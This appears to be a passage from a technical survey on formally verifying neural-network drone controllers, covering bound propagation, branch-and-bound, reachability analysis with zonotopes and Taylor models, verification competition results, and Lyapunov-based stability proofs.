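Interval propagation computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If each input $x_i$ to a layer lies within $r_i$ of a centre $c_i$, then the layer's weighted sums $Wx+b$ lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, entry by entry, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Because ReLU is nondecreasing, applying it to both ends of each range gives the ranges of the next layer's inputs.

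A network with one input and two neurons shows what goes wrong:

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1\le x\le 1.$$

The output rises from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$ and then stays at 1, like a thrust command that reaches its limit. Its true range is $[0,1]$. Interval propagation bounds the first neuron by $[0,2]$ and the second by $[0,1]$, and subtracting these intervals gives the looser bound $[-1,2]$.

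The output could reach −1 only if $x$ were −1 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. Interval arithmetic allows this because it treats the two neurons' inputs as independent, even though both are $x$. This is called the dependency problem, and it can affect any calculation in which a quantity appears more than once.

Splitting the input into smaller intervals tightens the bounds, but slowly. The output is constant where $x$ is positive, yet interval arithmetic on a piece of width $w$ gives a range from $1-w$ to $1+w$. Bounding the output to within 1% therefore requires 100 pieces. Cutting each of the planar quadrotor's six state variables into 100 pieces would produce a trillion boxes.

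### Straight lines instead of intervals

CROWN, an algorithm that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, keeps the connection to the input by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. Suppose that a neuron's sum $z$ lies between $\ell$ and $h$. If $\ell\ge 0$, ReLU returns $z$ exactly, and if $h\le 0$ it returns zero. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning that it is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others, and

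$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{h}{h-\ell}\,(z-\ell), \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid.

In the example, $x+1$ is never negative, so the first neuron equals $x+1$. The second is unstable, with $\ell=-1$ and $h=1$, so it lies between $\alpha x$ and $(x+1)/2$. Substituting these lines gives

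$$\frac{x+1}{2} \;\le\; u \;\le\; 1+(1-\alpha)x.$$

Over the whole box, $u$ therefore lies between 0 and $2-\alpha$. A slope of 0 gives $[0,2]$. A slope of 1 makes the two terms in $x$ cancel and gives the exact range, $[0,1]$.

For a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output, as Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN. The output is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. To get a lower bound, the algorithm replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its upper line. This leaves a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. Repeating the step eventually leaves a linear function of the inputs, $a^\top x+b$, whose minimum over the box is

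$$a^\top c-\sum_i |a_i|\,r_i+b.$$

One such pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The lines require $\ell$ and $h$ for every hidden neuron. The tightest values come from treating each neuron as an output and running the same procedure on the layers before it.

Since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, a program can adjust the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the bound. This version, called α-CROWN, can stop at any time and still give a valid bound. For the upper bound in the example, the gradient steps move $\alpha$ to 1.

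The best slopes do not always give the exact range. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ has a true range of $[0,0.5]$ over the same inputs, but both of its neurons are unstable, and the best slopes give $[-0.25,0.75]$.

### Branch-and-bound

Cutting the box in two can remove the remaining error. In the first example, a cut at $x=0$ makes the second neuron stable on both sides. The output is $x+1$ on the left and 1 on the right, so the range is exact for any slope. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$, both neurons are zero on the left. On the right, one neuron is still unstable, but the best slopes give $[0,0.5]$.

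Branch-and-bound automates this. The verifier keeps a list of boxes, bounds the network on each, discards every box on which the bound proves the property, and cuts the others in two. It stops when the list is empty, when it finds an input that violates the property, or when time runs out. To choose where to cut, α,β-CROWN usually multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound, then halves the range with the largest product. A graphics processor can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

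Verifiers can also split on a neuron. One branch assumes that its sum is positive and the other that it is negative. The assumption does not cut the box neatly, so it has to enter the bound in another way. If a branch assumes $g(x)\le 0$, then for any $\beta\ge 0$

$$f(x)\;\ge\; f(x)+\beta\, g(x)$$

on that branch, and a lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on $f$. The verifier optimizes $\beta$ together with the slopes, which explains the name α,β-CROWN. Splitting neurons suits image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs. Controllers have few inputs, so cutting the box is often better.

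In the worst case, the work still grows exponentially. Halving each of $n$ inputs once produces $2^n$ boxes, and $k$ unstable neurons can produce $2^k$ branches. Clip-and-Verify reduces the number of these subproblems by reusing the linear bounds. Where a bound already proves the property on part of a box, the method shrinks the box to fit the unproved part. On some benchmarks, this removed 96% of the subproblems.

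### SMT and mixed-integer solvers

Older exact methods hand the whole question to a general-purpose solver. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for an input that violates the property, using logical deduction to rule out combinations of active and inactive neurons. A mixed-integer solver needs each unstable neuron $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ in the form of linear inequalities with an on-off variable $s$:

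$$y\ge 0,\quad y\ge z,\quad y\le h\,s,\quad y\le z-\ell(1-s),\qquad s\in\{0,1\}.$$

Setting $s=1$ forces $y=z$, and $s=0$ forces $y=0$. Such solvers typically begin by letting $s$ take any value between 0 and 1, which allows every point in the triangle between the ReLU graph and CROWN's upper line. They then split on $s$, much as α,β-CROWN splits on neurons.

| Method | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)$ | Work |
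|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 | One forward pass |
| Lines, lower slope 0 | 0 to 2 | −0.5 to 1 | One backward pass per neuron |
| Lines, best slopes | 0 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.75 | Repeated backward passes |
| Best slopes, cut at $x=0$ | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Exponential in the worst case |
| SMT or mixed-integer | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | Exponential in the worst case |

Branch-and-bound with linear bounds can thus be as exact as the older solvers on ReLU networks, and each step takes less time. Zhou and colleagues tried the commercial solver Gurobi inside their branch-and-bound program. Even when limited to ten iterations, Gurobi took 2.47 seconds a round, compared with 0.0028 seconds for their routine on a graphics processor, and the accuracy was similar.

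Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, found the same pattern for complete control systems. Their branch-and-bound tool, CLIPPER, was 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than two tools based on mixed-integer programming. Exact solvers are still useful on small problems, and α,β-CROWN calls one for some smaller networks.

The mixed-integer form also depends on ReLU's straight segments. Smooth activation functions such as tanh have no exact equivalent in general, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, note. They bound a smooth network by its own quadratic approximation at the centre of the input set:

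$$f(x_c+\delta)\;\le\; f(x_c)+\nabla f(x_c)^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\nabla^2 f(x_c)\,\delta+\tfrac{L}{6}\lVert\delta\rVert^3,$$

where $L$ limits how fast the second derivatives can change. Halving the set divides the last term, the only one that stands for unknown behaviour, by eight. The quadratic bound therefore helps most on small sets, such as the pieces that branch-and-bound produces.

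*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) instead encloses each activation function between quadratic curves. It then combines the curves into a bound on the whole network's output using a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization over matrices.

### Policy and dynamics as one graph

The simplest way to bound the drone's motion is to compute the range of commands first and then feed it into the equations of motion, but the dependency problem returns. Take a system with one state variable, $x_{t+1}=x_t+0.1\,u_t$, and the stabilizing controller $u_t=-x_t$. If $x_t$ lies between −1 and 1, so does $u_t$, and adding the ranges puts $x_{t+1}$ between −1.1 and 1.1. The true closed loop is $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t$, which stays between −0.9 and 0.9. Computing the bounds separately makes a controller that shrinks the error appear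 able to enlarge it, and the discrepancy grows when a proof repeats the calculation over many time steps.

To avoid this, verifiers now bound the policy and the dynamics together. Li and colleagues describe both as a single computation graph, a network of elementary operations that pass their results to one another. CROWN can work backwards through any operation that has a linear lower and upper bound. Between 0 and π, for instance, the sine curve bends downwards, so a chord lies below it and a tangent above. Between −π and 0, the chord is the upper bound and the tangent is the lower. A range that includes both positive and negative angles needs two tangents.

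Products also have linear bounds. If $p\ge\ell_p$ and $q\ge\ell_q$, then $(p-\ell_p)(q-\ell_q)$ cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

$$pq\;\ge\;\ell_q\,p+\ell_p\,q-\ell_p\ell_q.$$

The upper limits of $p$ and $q$ give three more inequalities of this kind, known together as the McCormick envelope.

These rules tighten the bound for the planar quadrotor that holds its height with a total thrust of $mg/\cos\theta$. Separate intervals for thrust and cosine gave a vertical acceleration of −0.44 to 0.46 m/s², although the true value is zero. Splitting the tilt range of −0.3 to 0.3 radians at $\theta=0$ does not tighten this interval bound, because thrust and cosine take the same values on both halves. Linear bounds on each half, using a chord and the tangent at the midpoint for each function and the McCormick envelope for their product, narrow the acceleration range to about −0.12 to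 0.13 m/s². As the pieces get smaller, each halving divides the error by about four for the linear bounds but only about two for the intervals.

Composing many elementary bounds takes time, so Akinwande and colleagues bound each nonlinear term of the dynamics as a whole, using values they tabulate on a grid. On a unicycle model, their method took 12 seconds instead of 88, but the resulting set of states had 3.3 times the volume.

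Some proofs also need bounds on derivatives, for example to show that a function of the state keeps decreasing during flight. The derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs form a matrix called the Jacobian. The verifier adds operations to the graph that compute these derivatives by the chain rule, then bounds them like any other output.

### Is the size of the network the obstacle?

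Racing policies such as MonoRace's, with about ten thousand parameters, are small for these tools. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 verifiers on networks with up to 138 million parameters.

The closest comparison is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. The first attempts to verify their 186 test properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per property, and α,β-CROWN typically needed about two seconds.

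However, parameter count can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN verified all 18 properties of the 138-million-parameter image classifier, but those properties cover only slight changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel. A controller needs a proof over a much larger share of its possible inputs. MonoRace's policy has 24 inputs, and splitting each input's range in half once would produce about 17 million boxes, compared with 32 for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs. Bounding the policy's commands over one small box should be easy, but bounding them over every input it might receive in a race would be hard.

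Published results for closed loops support the view that the network's size is not the main difficulty. A stability benchmark for the planar quadrotor has only 275 network parameters, yet just two of the 13 tools solved all 80 instances, and the next best solved nine.

Akinwande and colleagues compared six tools on closed loops that run for many time steps. The table gives some of their results, in seconds.

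| System | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | 61.1 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, instance 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation, instance 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No result | No result |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | No result | No result |

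The number of state variables does not alone determine whether a tool can handle a problem. No tool could handle the quadrotor, which has 12 state variables and a horizon of 50 steps, or spacecraft docking, which has only four state variables. The airplane also has 12 state variables, but its horizon is only 20 steps, and CLIPPER computed its reachable states in 15 seconds. That is the time for computing the sets, not for a proof, because the airplane's safety property is false.

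The network also affects verification time. The two navigation instances have the same number of state variables and time steps, but the fastest tool took 36 times as long on one as on the other. Li and colleagues report that including the verifier's bounds in the training objective produced a planar quadrotor controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. How hard a network of a given size is to bound depends on how many of its neurons switch between active and inactive within the box.

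### Rounding errors

These bounds are proved for real-number arithmetic, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$, which evaluates to 0 in double precision because $2^{53}+1$ rounds to $2^{53}$. Doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1, so the result depends on the order of operations. A verifier that ignores rounding can report a lower bound slightly above the true minimum and therefore accept a false property as proved. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a method that found inputs showing that two verifiers were unsound in practice.

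The standard way to keep the bounds valid despite floating-point rounding error is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) also allows for every order in which the network might add its terms. This doubles the memory and more than doubles the number of arithmetic operations.

Bugs in a verifier's code can be a bigger problem than rounding errors. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave a wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample at least once. α,β-CROWN did so once, against 3,164 correct results. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had no such errors on the main set of benchmarks.

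For a network as small as MonoRace's, rounding in single precision should change a command by only a few parts in a million, unless large terms nearly cancel. A proof can account for this error by requiring the property to hold with a small margin. The margin has to be larger if the drone's processor runs the policy in fixed-point arithmetic, which rounds more coarsely.

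## Computing every state the drone can reach

Reachability analysis extends a bound on the policy's commands from a single instant to a whole flight. It starts from a set of states, computes a set that contains every state the drone could be in a moment later, and repeats this step until the flight ends. If none of the computed sets touches an obstacle, no flight from the starting set can hit one.

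### One step of the calculation

Suppose a drone stays level and moves only up and down. Its height relative to the target is $p$ metres and its vertical velocity is $v$ metres per second. Ten times a second, its policy sets the vertical acceleration to $a=-4p-4v$. A real policy would be a network, but this formula is easy to check by hand. $p$ and $v$ can each start anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1.

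The tool begins by bounding the policy's commands over this box. Here $a$ lies between −0.8 and 0.8 m/s². For a network, bound propagation would supply the range. The tool then encloses the motion. The drone holds each command for 0.1 seconds, so its next state is

$$p^+=p+0.1\,v+0.005\,a, \qquad v^+=v+0.1\,a.$$

Inserting the three ranges separately gives a velocity of up to 0.18 m/s, because of the dependency problem. Substituting the policy's formula first avoids it:

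$$p^+=0.98\,p+0.08\,v, \qquad v^+=-0.4\,p+0.6\,v.$$

Now the height stays within 0.106 m of the target and the velocity within 0.1 m/s of zero. These ranges form the next box, and the tool repeats the calculation from there.

The tool proves that the drone avoids an obstacle by checking that every computed set is clear of it. It proves that the drone reaches a goal by checking that one of the sets lies entirely inside the goal. If a set overlaps an obstacle, that does not prove that the drone can hit it, because the sets are over-approximations.

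Checking the drone's reachable states only at the control steps can miss a collision. A drone flying at 28 m/s covers 2.8 m in 0.1 seconds, enough to pass through an obstacle between two checks. Continuous-time tools therefore compute a tube, or flowpipe, that contains every state the drone can reach, including those between control steps.

### The wrapping effect

The two ranges above are exact for the box they came from, yet repeating the calculation goes badly wrong. If $r_p$ and $r_v$ are the half-widths of the box, each step changes them to

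$$r_p^+=0.98\,r_p+0.08\,r_v, \qquad r_v^+=0.4\,r_p+0.6\,r_v.$$

A half-width counts deviations in both directions, so the minus sign that brought the drone back to its target disappears. The box grows by about 5% a step. After 2.2 seconds it reaches 0.3 m below the target, where the earlier examples had a floor, and after five seconds it extends 1.2 m above and below the target. By then the real drone is within about a tenth of a millimetre of its target.

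The wrapping effect is the error that accumulates when a tool encloses the reachable states in a box that doesn't match their shape. After one step, the states the drone can reach form a slanted parallelogram. The tool draws a box around it, and the corners of that box contain states the drone can't reach. The next step moves those states along with the real ones and draws a new box around the result, which adds more unreachable states.

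Rotation shows it most clearly. Turn a square by 0.1 radian, draw the smallest upright square around it, and repeat. Each round multiplies the side by

$$\cos 0.1+\sin 0.1\approx 1.095,$$

so after ten rounds the side is about 2.5 times as long, although a rotation does not enlarge anything. Turning the original square by the full radian and boxing it once at the end gives a factor of only 1.38. Smaller steps do not help. As they shrink, the factor for each radian of rotation approaches $e$, or 2.72.

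### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

The remedy is to store a shape that can turn with the motion. A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a list of direction vectors $g_1,\dots,g_m$:

$$\Big\{\,c+\sum_{i=1}^m \xi_i\, g_i \;:\; -1\le \xi_i\le 1\,\Big\}.$$

A box is a zonotope whose vectors are all parallel to the axes. Applying a linear map to a zonotope's centre and each of its vectors gives the exact result, which is also a zonotope, so the tool never has to enclose it in a new box. For the level drone, this gives the correct value of a tenth of a millimetre after five seconds.

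A quadrotor's equations are nonlinear because its acceleration depends on thrust multiplied by the sine and cosine of the tilt. A tool can replace them with a linear approximation and add extra vectors to account for the error. The list of vectors then grows at every step, and merging vectors to shorten it brings back some of the wrapping. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the $\xi_i$, so the set can have curved sides.

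A Taylor model describes the state at time $t$ as a polynomial in the starting state and time, plus an interval for the error:

$$x(t)\in P(x_0,t)+I.$$

The tool first finds a polynomial that nearly solves the equations of motion over a short time. It then guesses an interval that bounds the polynomial's error, inserts both into the equations, and integrates. If the resulting error fits inside the guessed interval, the true solution lies within that interval of the polynomial. Otherwise, the tool tries a wider interval.

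Taylor models follow curved motion well but can become very large. With 12 state variables and time, a full cubic polynomial has 560 terms for each state variable. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) keeps only the linear terms and, optionally, products of time with the state variables. The coefficient tables then have a fixed size, which suits a graphics processor.

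The method took about as long as immrax, a tool that propagates intervals, on 128 random starting sets for a quadrotor. But the sets immrax computed were much larger, and in up to 95% of the trials they became infinite.

### The 12-state quadrotor benchmark

The standard test for such tools is ARCH-COMP, an annual competition in which participants verify a shared list of control systems. *ARCH-COMP25 category report* (Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with five tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) found that four of them gave essentially the same verdicts a year later on the same 12 problems and the same hardware.

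One of the problems involves a quadrotor with 12 state variables. It starts exactly level and not rotating, with a position within 0.4 m of the origin and a velocity of at most 0.4 m/s along each axis. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sets the thrust and two turning forces ten times a second. The drone has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m and settle there within five seconds.

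| Tool | Sets it uses | Result in 2026 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | Polynomial zonotopes | Proved | 33 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models, linear bounds for the network | Proved, with the starting set cut into 1,024 pieces | 58 minutes |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models, zonotopes for the network | Proved only for starts within 0.004 | 10 seconds |
| immrax | Boxes and polytopes | None listed | |

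Sasaki and colleagues describe CORA's and CROWN-Reach's times as broadly comparable to those of 2025. JuliaReach's starting set is a hundredth as wide as the official one in six dimensions, so it would take a trillion sets of that size to cover the official one.

In contrast to these successes, no tool in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, including CORA, could handle a discrete-time version of the same quadrotor. That version moves in jumps of 0.1 seconds and treats the rates of change as constant during each jump. This changes how the closed loop behaves, so a proof for one version does not carry over to the other.

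Even how often a policy samples the state can change the verification result. In the same competition, three tools proved that a network swings a pendulum into its target range in time, assuming that the network updates its command every 0.05 seconds. An analysis with immrax modelled the same network as reacting continuously and found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives too late.

### How far this is from a race

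The benchmark's network has about nine thousand parameters, almost as many as MonoRace's, but its flight is far gentler. The drone starts level at no more than 0.7 m/s, while MonoRace reaches 28 m/s. In five seconds at race pace, MonoRace passes six or seven gates. The benchmark has no gates or obstacles and restricts only the altitude, so the drone may drift sideways any distance. Its equations also leave out drag, wind, motor lag and any limit on thrust, which are most of what makes fast flight difficult.

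The control rate also matters, because the bounds can loosen with each command. The benchmark network issues 50 commands in five seconds, while MonoRace's policy issues 2,500. In another ARCH-COMP problem, a network balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, acting every 0.02 seconds. Only CORA proved the property, and only for a starting set 40% as wide in each dimension as the original. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail on this problem because the control steps are so frequent.

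### Cutting the set in mid-flight

CLIPPER, the branch-and-bound tool by Akinwande and colleagues, can split the starting set as well as a set it has computed for the middle of the flight. It then computes separate, tighter bounds for each piece over the remaining steps.

In tests with 96 pieces allowed, adding cuts partway through the motion made the final sets 1.4 times smaller for a unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for a rotating rigid body than cutting only at the start. The computation took 25% longer for the unicycle and 15% longer for the rigid body.

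CLIPPER normally encloses the drone's possible states in a box after every step. Where this fails to prove a property, it can bound a later state directly in terms of the starting state and all the disturbances so far, which preserves the links between variables and between times. It still reports each set as a box. Akinwande and colleagues say wrapping is probably why CORA does better on vehicles whose heading changes.

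CLIPPER produced results on 10 of 12 problems, and CORA on eight. CLIPPER did not split a neuron in any of these runs. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the initial pass. Most of the looseness came from the dynamics, so smaller networks would have helped little.

### Working backwards from the obstacle

Forward analysis computes the states the drone can reach, while backward analysis computes the states from which it can reach a given obstacle or goal. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is an older method that does this on a grid of states.

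Disturbances make two backward sets necessary. If $\text{next}(x)$ is the set of states that can follow $x$, the two sets for a target $S$ are

$$\text{may}(S)=\{x:\text{next}(x)\cap S\neq\emptyset\}, \qquad \text{must}(S)=\{x:\text{next}(x)\subseteq S\}.$$

Suppose a closed loop is $x_{t+1}=0.9\,x_t+w$, where the gust $w$ can be anything between −0.05 and 0.05, and let $S$ be the states within 0.1 of zero. Some gust leads into $S$ from any state within 0.167 of zero (the "may" set), but every gust leads there only from states within 0.056 of zero (the "must" set). If $S$ is an obstacle, the drone has to keep out of the "may" set, and if $S$ is a goal, only the "must" set guarantees arrival. A sound tool can therefore overestimate the "may" set and underestimate the "must" set, but not the reverse.

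Backward steps take a lot of computation because a network is easy to evaluate forwards but hard to invert. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses an optimizer to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable from which the drone might enter the target. It then repeats the search inside the resulting box. On the rotating rigid body, repeating the search made the box about 200 times smaller. For the "must" set, the paper's best method samples states, fits a box among those that reach the target, and uses a forward calculation to confirm that every state in the box does too.

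FABRIC computes reachable sets forward for most of the flight and backward for the last few steps. If the final forward set lies inside the goal's "must" set, the drone reaches the goal. If all the forward sets avoid the obstacle and the final one also avoids the obstacle's "may" sets, the drone does not collide with it.

For a unicycle with a 50-step horizon, FABRIC computed 47 steps forward and three backward. With the largest of three networks, it took 385 seconds to prove arrival and 409 to prove avoidance. A purely forward calculation took 2,928 seconds to prove both, so FABRIC was 3.7 times as fast. On an easier problem, a cart attached to a spring, the backward steps took more time than they saved. For the rotating body, FABRIC took about twice as long as the forward calculation to prove both properties. None of the systems had more than six state variables, while the ARCH-COMP quadrotor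 has twelve.

### Training a policy whose sets stay small

Researchers can train a policy that is easier to verify rather than improve the verifier. ARCH-COMP's navigation problem tests this with two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. One network learned from single states, as in standard reinforcement learning, and the other learned from small sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds for the second.

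Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) made an earlier attempt to train drones this way in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*. Their motivating example is a drone that needs 50 steps to pass through a field of obstacles. It should fly as fast as possible, with a proof that it hits nothing and keeps its angle within a safe range for all 50 steps.

Requiring proof of safety over the full horizon from the start makes training very hard, so the training program begins with a short horizon and lengthens it gradually. As a policy learns to be safe at step 20, it can become unsafe at step 5. To prevent this, the program stores starting states that led to a violation or a near miss at any step and keeps training on them. It can also save a policy that is safe from only some starting states and train another for the rest. The drone then uses the policy trained for its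 starting state.

The resulting controllers were proved safe over horizons up to ten times as long as those of five earlier methods, and they stayed safe in tests well beyond the proved horizon. But the proofs use a neural network to represent the dynamics, and Wu and colleagues assume this network is known. The proofs therefore apply to a real drone only to the extent that the network reproduces its motion.

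Shen and Chou build the reachability calculation into the training objective. Their program can compute how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would change the size of the sets. For a controller, it minimizes

$$\text{tracking error}+\lambda\,\log(1+V),$$

where $V$ is the total width of the sets over the flight and $\lambda$ determines how much that width counts. In simulated quadrotor tests, this made the sets much tighter at a slight cost in accuracy.

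Training repeats the calculation many times, so it must be fast. On a graphics processor, it took 0.14 seconds for one quadrotor and 0.20 seconds for a swarm of six with 72 state variables. The swarm's computed position ranges over 100 steps were on average 1.37 times as wide as the ranges covered by 100,000 random simulations. Random simulations miss some extremes, so the computed ranges exceed the true ranges by less than this.

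The gap between the computed and sampled volumes grew with flight length. At the original horizon, the typical computed volume for a quadrotor with a neural controller was 1.9 times the sampled one. With a horizon five times as long, it was 18.6 times the sampled one, excluding the 42% of cases where the computed volume became infinite. Splitting the range of attitudes into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite cases to 24%.

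The calculation is also fast enough for planning. In the one hardware demonstration, a robot arm pushed an object to a goal while the planner recomputed its sets about ten times a second. The quadrotor flew only in simulation.

### A glider with eleven neurons

Even a very small network can be hard to verify if the drone's aerodynamics are complicated. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2025) studies a centimetre-scale glider modelled on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. The glider steers by shifting its centre of mass. It has six state variables, and its policy has only 11 hidden neurons.

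The equations for the wing's lift, drag and turning forces contain many nonlinear terms in its angle to the airflow. CORA could not process the full equations, so Kessler and colleagues simplified them. The sets of reachable states still grew explosively unless the tool used time steps of 0.01 seconds, and some runs took more than eight hours. The starting set could cover a range of heights but had to fix the other five variables at exact values.

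Within these limits, Kessler and colleagues proved that one network brings the glider to within two length units of its planned path after 20 seconds. This network had undergone adversarial training, which made it less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The proof failed for a network trained on the same data without adversarial training. They caution that the two networks may also differ in how accurately they steer, so the difference in sensitivity might not explain the whole result.

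The original goal was to show that, from some moment on, the glider stays near its path for as long as it is in the air. CORA computes sets only up to a fixed time, so the analysis covers 20 seconds of flight instead.

### What happens after the last step

A proof with a horizon of five seconds does not rule out a crash at 5.1 seconds. The quadrotor benchmark restricts only the altitude, so a drone that satisfies it may still be tilted or drifting when the horizon ends. Extending the proof means computing more steps, and the sets can grow at each step.

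There is one way to escape the horizon. If the set at some later time $T$ lies inside the starting set,

$$R_T\subseteq X_0,$$

then whatever holds between 0 and $T$ also holds between $T$ and $2T$, and so on forever. This requires the policy and the dynamics to stay the same over time. For the level drone, the exact set after four steps lies within 0.094 m and 0.082 m/s of zero, inside the starting box. A calculation covering 0.4 seconds therefore proves that this drone never gets more than 0.11 m from its target. With boxes the proof never succeeds, because they grow at every step.

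In a race, the same argument would cover any number of laps if the set of states at the end of a lap fitted inside the set at its start. The argument can't work for the quadrotor benchmark as it stands, even if the target were at the starting height, because all the starting states are exactly level. A later set that includes even slightly tilted states cannot fit inside the starting set. The starting set would need to include a range of values for each of the 12 variables, and the policy would have to return every variable to its starting range.

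## Proving return to hover with Lyapunov functions

Reachability analysis tracks the drone's motion step by step, so its proofs usually cover only the steps computed. With a Lyapunov function $V$, like those SCORE tests by random search, the proof needs only a condition on a single step, not the drone's whole trajectory. If $V$ keeps falling at a fixed rate, the drone converges to hover.

The hard part of a Lyapunov proof is finding $V$, which reachability analysis does not need because it uses only the policy and the equations of motion. There is no general formula for $V$, so researchers train it, often together with the policy.

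### The conditions and the proof

For a closed loop $x_{t+1}=f(x_t,\pi(x_t))$ with target state $x^*$, the conditions are

$$V(x^*)=0,\qquad V(x)>0 \ \text{ for } x\neq x^*,\qquad V(x_{t+1})\le(1-\kappa)\,V(x_t),$$

where $\kappa$ is a fixed rate between 0 and 1. They don't have to hold everywhere. It is enough that they hold on a bounded sublevel set $S=\{x: V(x)<\rho\}$, which contains all states whose value is below some threshold $\rho$.

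A drone that starts in $S$ has a value below $\rho$. After one time step its value is lower, so it is still in $S$, and the same argument applies to every later step. $S$ is therefore forward invariant. The third condition also gives $V(x_t)\le(1-\kappa)^t\,V(x_0)$, so $V(x_t)$ shrinks towards zero. Since $V$ is continuous and is zero only at the target, the state must approach the target. $S$ is thus a certified region of attraction, though the true region may be larger.

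The level drone from the reachability examples shows how this works. Its height $p$ and vertical velocity $v$ change by

$$p^+=0.98\,p+0.08\,v, \qquad v^+=-0.4\,p+0.6\,v$$

every tenth of a second. One Lyapunov function for it is

$$V=3p^2+(p+v)^2.$$

Inserting the equations of motion shows that $V$ falls by at least 16% at every step, from any state. After 27 steps, or 2.7 seconds, it is below 1% of its starting value.

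The same function proves that the drone doesn't hit the floor 0.3 m below its target. If $V$ starts below 0.27, it stays below 0.27, so $3p^2$ does too, and $p$ stays within 0.3 m of the target at every control step. Unlike interval boxes, the sublevel sets of $V$ are slanted ellipses that fit the drone's motion, and each step maps an ellipse into a smaller one.

In continuous time the third condition becomes $\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0$, where $f$ is now the rate of change of the state. The left-hand side is the rate at which $V$ changes during flight.

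### Training the policy and the function together

The method in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, by Lujie Yang and colleagues, starts by choosing formulas that satisfy as many of the conditions as possible automatically. For the planar quadrotor, the function is

$$V(x)=(x-x^*)^\top(\epsilon I+R^\top R)(x-x^*),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, $I$ is the identity matrix and $R$ is a matrix of trainable numbers. Whatever $R$ is, $V$ is zero at hover and positive elsewhere. Only the decrease remains to be proved.

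The policy needs a similar precaution. Its formula subtracts the network's output at hover and adds the correct hover thrust, so a hovering drone receives exactly the command that keeps it hovering. If the policy commands anything else there, the drone cannot rest at the target and the proof does not hold. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested the published controllers of an earlier method and found that none met this requirement. One applied a force of 0.37 at a target where the correct force was zero.

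Training then alternates between searching for violations and removing them. The program samples states in a box around hover and moves each one by gradient ascent towards higher values of

$$\min\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(F(x))+c_0\,H(x),\ \ \rho-V(x)\big), \qquad F(x)=V(x^+)-(1-\kappa)V(x).$$

Here $x^+$ is the next state, $H$ measures how far $x^+$ lies outside the box, and $c_0$ is a weight. The expression is positive only if the state is inside the sublevel set and either $V$ falls too slowly or $x^+$ lies outside the box.

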